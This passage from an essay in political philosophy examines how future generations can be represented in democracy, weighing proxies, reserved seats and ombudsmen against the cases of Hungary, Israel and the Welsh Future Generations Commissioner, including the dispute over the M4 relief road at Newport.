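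This doesn't quite follow, because a woman with a contaminated well can be glad that she exists and still have an interest in clean water. Tännsjö could reply that no decision of ours would have given her clean water, since if we had chosen a safer store, somebody else would have existed in her place and had the clean water. A proxy who asks for the safer store is therefore looking after future people as a class, but isn't improving the life of anyone who would have drunk from the contaminated well.

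Rose (2019) argues in *Non-identity* that nobody can bring the personal interests of unborn individuals into politics, so proxies can only voice general interests that we can plausibly attribute to future people. He sees nothing wrong with that. Politics treats the living in the same way, to a lesser extent. Governments usually consider citizens' interests in aggregate, and what matters is that they are citizens with equal rights, whatever their genes. Rose also objects that the non-identity problem would justify any status quo, because the people who owe their existence to that status quo would always have to accept it. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the problem as an excuse, but neither Parfit nor Tännsjö does.

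The democracy-based case has its best chance of succeeding if it relies on Rose's point about general interests. A town councillor represents "the residents" even when she votes on a housing estate that will change who the residents are. We could likewise apply the all-affected principle to a position, such as being a citizen of Wales in 2176, and say that a decision affects the position whoever fills it. If the proxy judged policies by how well the people in that position would live, he would prefer A to B however many people B produced. He would also prefer a world of ten extremely happy people to one of 10 billion very happy people, so he would still need a theory of how many people there should be.

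The change also weakens the principle's original appeal. Excluding women from the vote was wrong because particular women had to live with decisions in which they had no say. Giving a proxy to a position does not give any particular person a say, and the councillor's residents can vote her out, which future citizens cannot do. Rose calls the attitude we should take towards future people "reflective paternalism". He thinks that since we cannot avoid shaping their lives, we should do so knowingly and with regard for their right to govern themselves later. This is good advice for a guardian, but following it does not make the guardian a democratic representative.

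### Voting for the right answer

Tännsjö would not try to represent absent people. He distinguishes democracy as a way of adding up interests from democracy as a way of finding the right answer, and recommends the second for decisions about the distant future. Living voters would ask which policy is morally right, and nobody would have to pretend that future people were taking part.

He relies on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose three people judge a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 65% of the time, and a larger group will do better. For this to work, the question must have a correct answer, voters must try to find it, and on average they must do better than chance. If each of the three has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, and adding voters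 lowers that chance further.

The usual complaint about elections is that voters favour themselves over later people, which could easily push their chances of judging correctly below half on these questions. Tännsjö postpones designing a system that would avoid this. An official who gave voters good evidence about a policy's long-term effects might improve their chances without claiming to speak for anyone unborn.

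## Unelected guardians and capture by present interests

An official who only supplies evidence leaves the decision to voters, but many proposals go further. Suppose voters elect a government that has promised a motorway, and a guardian for future people stops it. The voters can fairly ask what entitles someone they did not elect to overrule them. A guardian with that power seems to need a mandate, which unborn people cannot give. A guardian who may only publish a critical report overrules nobody and needs no such mandate, but may change very little. The government could read the report and build the motorway anyway, and the guardian would not have helped the people who will have to live with the road.

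### Why numbers do not supply a mandate

A supporter of the democracy-based case might say that future people's numbers justify the guardian's power, but giving them a vote each would leave every generation in the minority while it was alive. Wales has roughly three million people. If each generation were the same size, the next ten would contain thirty million, and a proxy who cast one vote for each of them would outvote the living ten to one on every question. The living would no longer govern themselves, and neither would the next generation, because its own successors would outvote it when it came of age.

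Giving future people a smaller share avoids this, but the living then have to choose the share, and even a small one can matter a great deal. In a chamber of 100 with five reserved seats, as in Ekeli's scheme, a bill needs 51 votes. If the five vote together, they decide the result whenever 46 to 50 of the 95 ordinary members support the bill. They could defeat a bill that ordinary members supported 50 to 45. Five seats may be a reasonable number, but it can't be derived from any count of future people.

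Ekeli's power of delay is easier to defend than the veto, because it postpones a law until voters have had another chance to choose their legislators. But governments often harm later people by doing nothing, for instance by not building a flood wall, and a guardian who can only delay or block laws cannot get the wall built.

### An ombudsman who cannot compel

An ombudsman investigates public bodies and recommends changes, usually without any power to enforce them. In *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, Beckman and Uggla (2017) defend such an office for future generations. They think that because it cannot punish or compel anyone, parliaments and governments would accept it more readily, and it fits several conceptions of democratic legitimacy. They use examples of ombudsmen in other fields to argue that it can still sometimes make a political difference.

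Hungary began with a stronger office. Its parliament voted almost unanimously in 2007 to create an ombudsman for future generations, and in May 2008 elected Sándor Fülöp to the post by a two-thirds majority, according to *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021). Fülöp could call on anyone illegally damaging the environment to stop. If that failed, he could ask a court to stop them and make them repair the damage (Krajnyák, 2023, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*). He could also challenge laws before the Constitutional Court.

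A new constitution took effect in January 2012, along with a law that merged the separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of two deputies. The post lost its powers against polluters, and its holder now has to ask the commissioner to take a law to the Constitutional Court. Fülöp had asked that court to review the merger, but the new commissioner inherited the case and chose not to continue it, so the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in 2012 because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, an account by the merged office itself (AJBH).

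There is little evidence that Hungary weakened the office because it was too powerful. The merger also absorbed the ombudsmen for civil rights and for national minorities, and the usual explanation for it is that several independent ombudsmen might interpret the law in conflicting ways. Krajnyák adds that Fülöp seldom used his powers against polluters, partly because using them meant doing the environmental authorities' work for them. Those powers were in any case aimed at lawbreakers, so they did little to restrain voters.

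Debisso and Szabó defend the merged structure, arguing that the deputy still acts independently in his own field and gains from working with a commissioner who protects the living. Marcel Szabó was the deputy from 2012 to 2016, so he is defending an arrangement he worked under, though he also knows it first-hand.

Israel is a better example of a parliament that came to fear an office it had created. Its commissioner could ask parliamentary committees for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice gave him an informal veto when a deadline was close. Parliament abolished the office in 2007, after six years, and Krajnyák attributes this to its cost and to fears that it had too much authority to interfere. An office with the right to give advice can therefore obstruct legislation, depending on who controls the timetable.

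### The motorway at Newport

The Welsh commissioner has no such control over the timetable. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the Welsh Government's plan for the "black route", a 23-kilometre motorway south of Newport that would have relieved traffic on the M4 but crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. After an inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector found a "compelling case" for building it. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) records that Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, rejected the road in June 2019 and that Howe called this a "brave decision".

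Drakeford's reasons make it hard to tell whether this was a success for an office that can only advise. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), begins with the cost. The cabinet had decided in April not to pay for the road, given the other demands on its budget. Drakeford adds that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Levels. He mentions the Future Generations Act only to say that cancelling the road would not breach it, and he does not mention the commissioner. Howe's long public opposition may have made the road easier to refuse, but many other people were arguing against it too.

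The question has since come back. On 6 October 2026 Derek Walker, Howe's successor, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The Plaid Cymru government ruled out the black route but announced an 18-month study of other "roads-based" options. These could still include a new motorway south of the city, according to a BBC report quoted by Ames (2026, *In search of the least best solution*). Walker replied that the plans must pass a "future generations test".

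Rhun ap Iorwerth, now First Minister, said in a leaders' debate during the election campaign that he supported a new road, though his party's manifesto did not mention the M4, according to Swansea Bay News' *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’*. If Walker had been able to veto the study, he would have overruled a government a few months after its leader put his position to voters. Because he has no veto, ministers can hear his warning and carry on. Beckman and Uggla's defence requires that ministers have this freedom, but it is also why a critic might doubt that the office is worth paying for.

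There is more evidence of the office's influence on how the government runs itself. In a March 2026 written answer in the Senedd, *WQ98173* (2026), the minister for social justice credited the commissioner's reviews with helping to bring about a legal duty on socially responsible procurement and with prompting an internal reform plan. The government appoints the commissioner, so its praise is not neutral evidence, but the changes it cites are specific. Advice may work best on matters that no party has fought an election over.

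### Courts, central banks and repeal

Defenders of stronger guardians reply that democracies already let unelected people limit majorities. Constitutional courts strike down laws and central banks set interest rates, and few people think that either makes a country undemocratic. On this view, a guardian with a veto would be another such institution.

The comparison with courts works best for a guardian who enforces a short list of basic rights. A court applies an adopted text and hears from the people whose rights are at stake, who can appeal or complain if it misunderstands them. A guardian who may block anything that does "substantial harm" to future people, as Rupert Read proposes, has much less guidance. Debisso and Szabó recognise this difficulty in Hungary, where the ombudsman had to decide for himself where his remit should stop, because almost any law may affect future generations,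 including laws on schools, health care and public debt. That is tolerable in an adviser, but an official with a veto would be setting the limits of his own power over voters.

Central banks usually have a narrower task, such as keeping inflation near a target, and everyone can see within a few years whether they have succeeded. If a guardian blocks a waste storage site because it might leak in 150 years, no one will be able to tell within the guardian's lifetime whether the decision was right.

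A second reply is that parliament can repeal whatever it creates. Israel and Hungary show that this check is real. In Wales, the Welsh Conservatives' 2026 election manifesto, *Fix Wales*, promised to "abolish the post and office" of the commissioner in a list of cuts to waste. It also promised to build the M4 relief road and to give more powers to the Older People's Commissioner, who, unlike Walker, represents people who can vote.

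The power to repeal a guardian's office leaves voters with the last word, which makes a weak office easy to justify but does less to justify a strong one. If a parliament gave an archbishop a veto over its laws, its freedom to take that power back would not make his vetoes democratic in the meantime. If defenders entrench the guardian in the constitution to protect it from hostile majorities, they lose much of this reply. If they leave it easy to abolish, a guardian who wants to keep the office has a reason to avoid the decisions voters care about most, some of which will matter most to future people.

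### Why a silent constituency is useful

The second objection is that present interest groups will capture the guardians' authority over voters and use it for themselves. That authority would be less worrying if it were sure to be used for future people. But future people can't complain when a proxy misrepresents them, as trade union members can when their leader does, so any group that wants something now has a reason to get its own demands presented as those of future people.

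The motorway dispute shows how easily people can disagree about what future generations would want. Howe thought the black route was a short-term solution that ignored the purpose of the Act. Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* that the government of the day told the inquiry her suggestion of a conflict with the Act was "wholly unwarranted". The inspector thought that, with new ditches and replacement land, the Levels would be larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term. A business lobby could have quoted him and sincerely claimed that future people would want both the road and the wetland, and no future person could have contradicted the lobby or Howe.

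Howe's career could also have led a critic to predict that she would protect the government that appointed her. A copy of her evidence to the inquiry, Howe (2021), lists nine years as a Cardiff councillor and a period as special adviser to two First Ministers. She publicly opposed the government's largest road scheme, which is fairly good evidence that the government had not captured her. Her opposition does not rule out influence by groups that shared her view of the road.

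### Choosing the electorate

Andrew Dobson's scheme illustrates the problem because it would let the environmental lobby choose the proxies. Ekeli objects that this electorate is too narrow. Its members may know a lot about biodiversity, but future people will also inherit public debts, hospitals and armies, and environmentalists have no special claim to speak about those. They also disagree with other citizens about questions such as nuclear power, where both sides say they are protecting the future, and Dobson's scheme would give one side extra seats.

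The scheme would also give outsiders a reason to join. If membership of an environmental group carried a second vote, a hauliers' association could encourage its drivers to sign up. The groups could keep them out by testing applicants' beliefs, but then existing members would decide who gets a second vote.

Ekeli avoids both problems by giving every citizen a second vote, but his proposal creates two others. Only parties founded to protect future people may stand for his reserved seats, so the courts would have to decide which parties qualify. A party might argue that economic growth is the best inheritance and that Wales should therefore build more motorways. It might be a front for construction companies, or its founders might sincerely believe this. Judges could look at its funding, but a ban on company money would not settle whether the party was sincere. If they tried to settle whether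 its view was correct, they would be deciding a political dispute.

The other difficulty is that the people who cast the second vote are the same people whose impatience is supposed to make the reserved seats necessary. One party might tell them that protecting the future requires higher fuel taxes, and another that new technology will take care of it. Both parties would qualify for the seats, and voters could choose the second while still believing they were protecting the future. The seats would then go to whichever party said future people needed the least sacrifice from present voters, and its members could use their special standing to defend doing very little.

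### Fair pay and data centres

Two of the Welsh commissioner's recent proposals are test cases for recognising capture. The first, listed in the Welsh Government's (2026) response to Walker's main report, is that all public sector organisations commit by 2027 to a plan for accreditation as Real Living Wage employers. The Real Living Wage is a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, which campaigners calculate from the cost of living. In November 2026 he went further into current controversy by calling for a pause on all AI data centres (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

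The wage proposal looks like the more suspicious of the two, because it most directly helps low-paid workers alive today, who already have votes and trade unions. But the Act covers much more than protection of the distant future. It defines sustainable development as improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales, and its goals include decent work and a more equal society. The office itself also links living standards to the future in its fictional foreword from 2050, where Ameerah thanks today's Wales because "people have enough to live good lives". Better pay may well help children, who grow up healthier and have children of their own.

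Hungary's office has done something similar. In 2013 the town of Ózd shut off public standpipes because some poor families had not paid their bills. The ombudsman and the commissioner jointly argued that everyone has a right to a minimum of drinking water. They linked this to protecting water for later generations, although the people who needed the standpipes were already alive.

A pause on data centres has a more obvious connection to the future, since buildings and power lines last for decades and the Act's goal of a prosperous Wales includes using resources within environmental limits. It is also one side of a current political dispute. The Welsh Conservatives want to make the most of "AI growth zones", and a supporter of the zones could say that future people will be grateful for the industry.

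Neither proposal is good evidence of capture. Both fall within a mandate that an elected legislature wrote, and a commissioner who ignored pay or equality would be neglecting part of it. But the mandate is so broad that a captured commissioner could have made the same recommendations for the same stated reasons. A better test would be whether Walker ever recommends something his usual allies dislike, such as limiting a popular form of spending to reduce the debt that later taxpayers will inherit. A narrower mandate would make capture easier to spot, but it would also have reduced the range of subjects on which Howe and Walker could make recommendations.

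### Whether the role changes the people

Jensen's "Münchhausen problem" makes capture look unavoidable, since people who neglect the future would be choosing its guardians. His claim that people who do care hardly need guardians is weaker, because people often care about something in general but neglect it when it requires sacrifice. Someone who wants to save for old age may still arrange for the money to leave her account before she can spend it. Hungary's office began in a similar way. A civic group, Védegylet, published a draft law in 2000 and ran a "shadow" ombudsman to show what the office could do. Two attempts in parliament failed before legislators voted almost unanimously to create the office in 2007. They cared enough to create a guardian, but might still have given in to the temptation to neglect the future without one. The problem of who chooses remains, though, because the politicians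 who will later face that temptation also choose the next guardian and can reduce his powers.

Economists in Japan have tested a version of Zwarthoed's reply that a proxy's presence may change what living people care about. They had small groups decide how much money to take and how much to leave for later groups, and in some groups they asked one member to speak for an imaginary future generation. Groups with such a member chose the sustainable option more often. This supports the idea that a proxy can influence the people around her, even when she was an ordinary participant a few minutes earlier. But the sums were small, the role soon ended, and no lobby was trying to win her over, so we can infer little from the result about an official who serves for seven years.

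The Welsh record is less encouraging. Welsh Labour cancelled the relief road in 2019, three years after Howe became commissioner. Groves (2026) reported in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* that the party, now out of government, put forward a motion on 21 October 2026 calling for work on a relief road to begin. Its leader, Ken Skates, who was transport minister when the road was cancelled, now backs an amended version of the black route, according to Black (2026) in *A U-turn too far*. A decade of commissioners does not seem to have permanently changed the party's mind, at least about this road. Skates could reply that he has weighed the needs of future people and thinks they will want the road.

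Setälä's response to the risk of misrepresentation is inclusive deliberation, in which people with different interests and experience examine claims made on behalf of future people. A proxy who said that future people need a motorway would have to persuade hauliers, commuters stuck at Newport, residents of the Levels and a climate scientist. If the claim mainly served the hauliers, someone in the room would have a reason to point this out. None of these people could speak with the authority of the unborn, but they could make it harder for one group to claim that authority.

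This protects better against capture by one group than against neglect of unborn people by every group. Commuters, residents, scientists and hauliers might disagree about the route but still agree to pay for it with a loan that falls due after they die.
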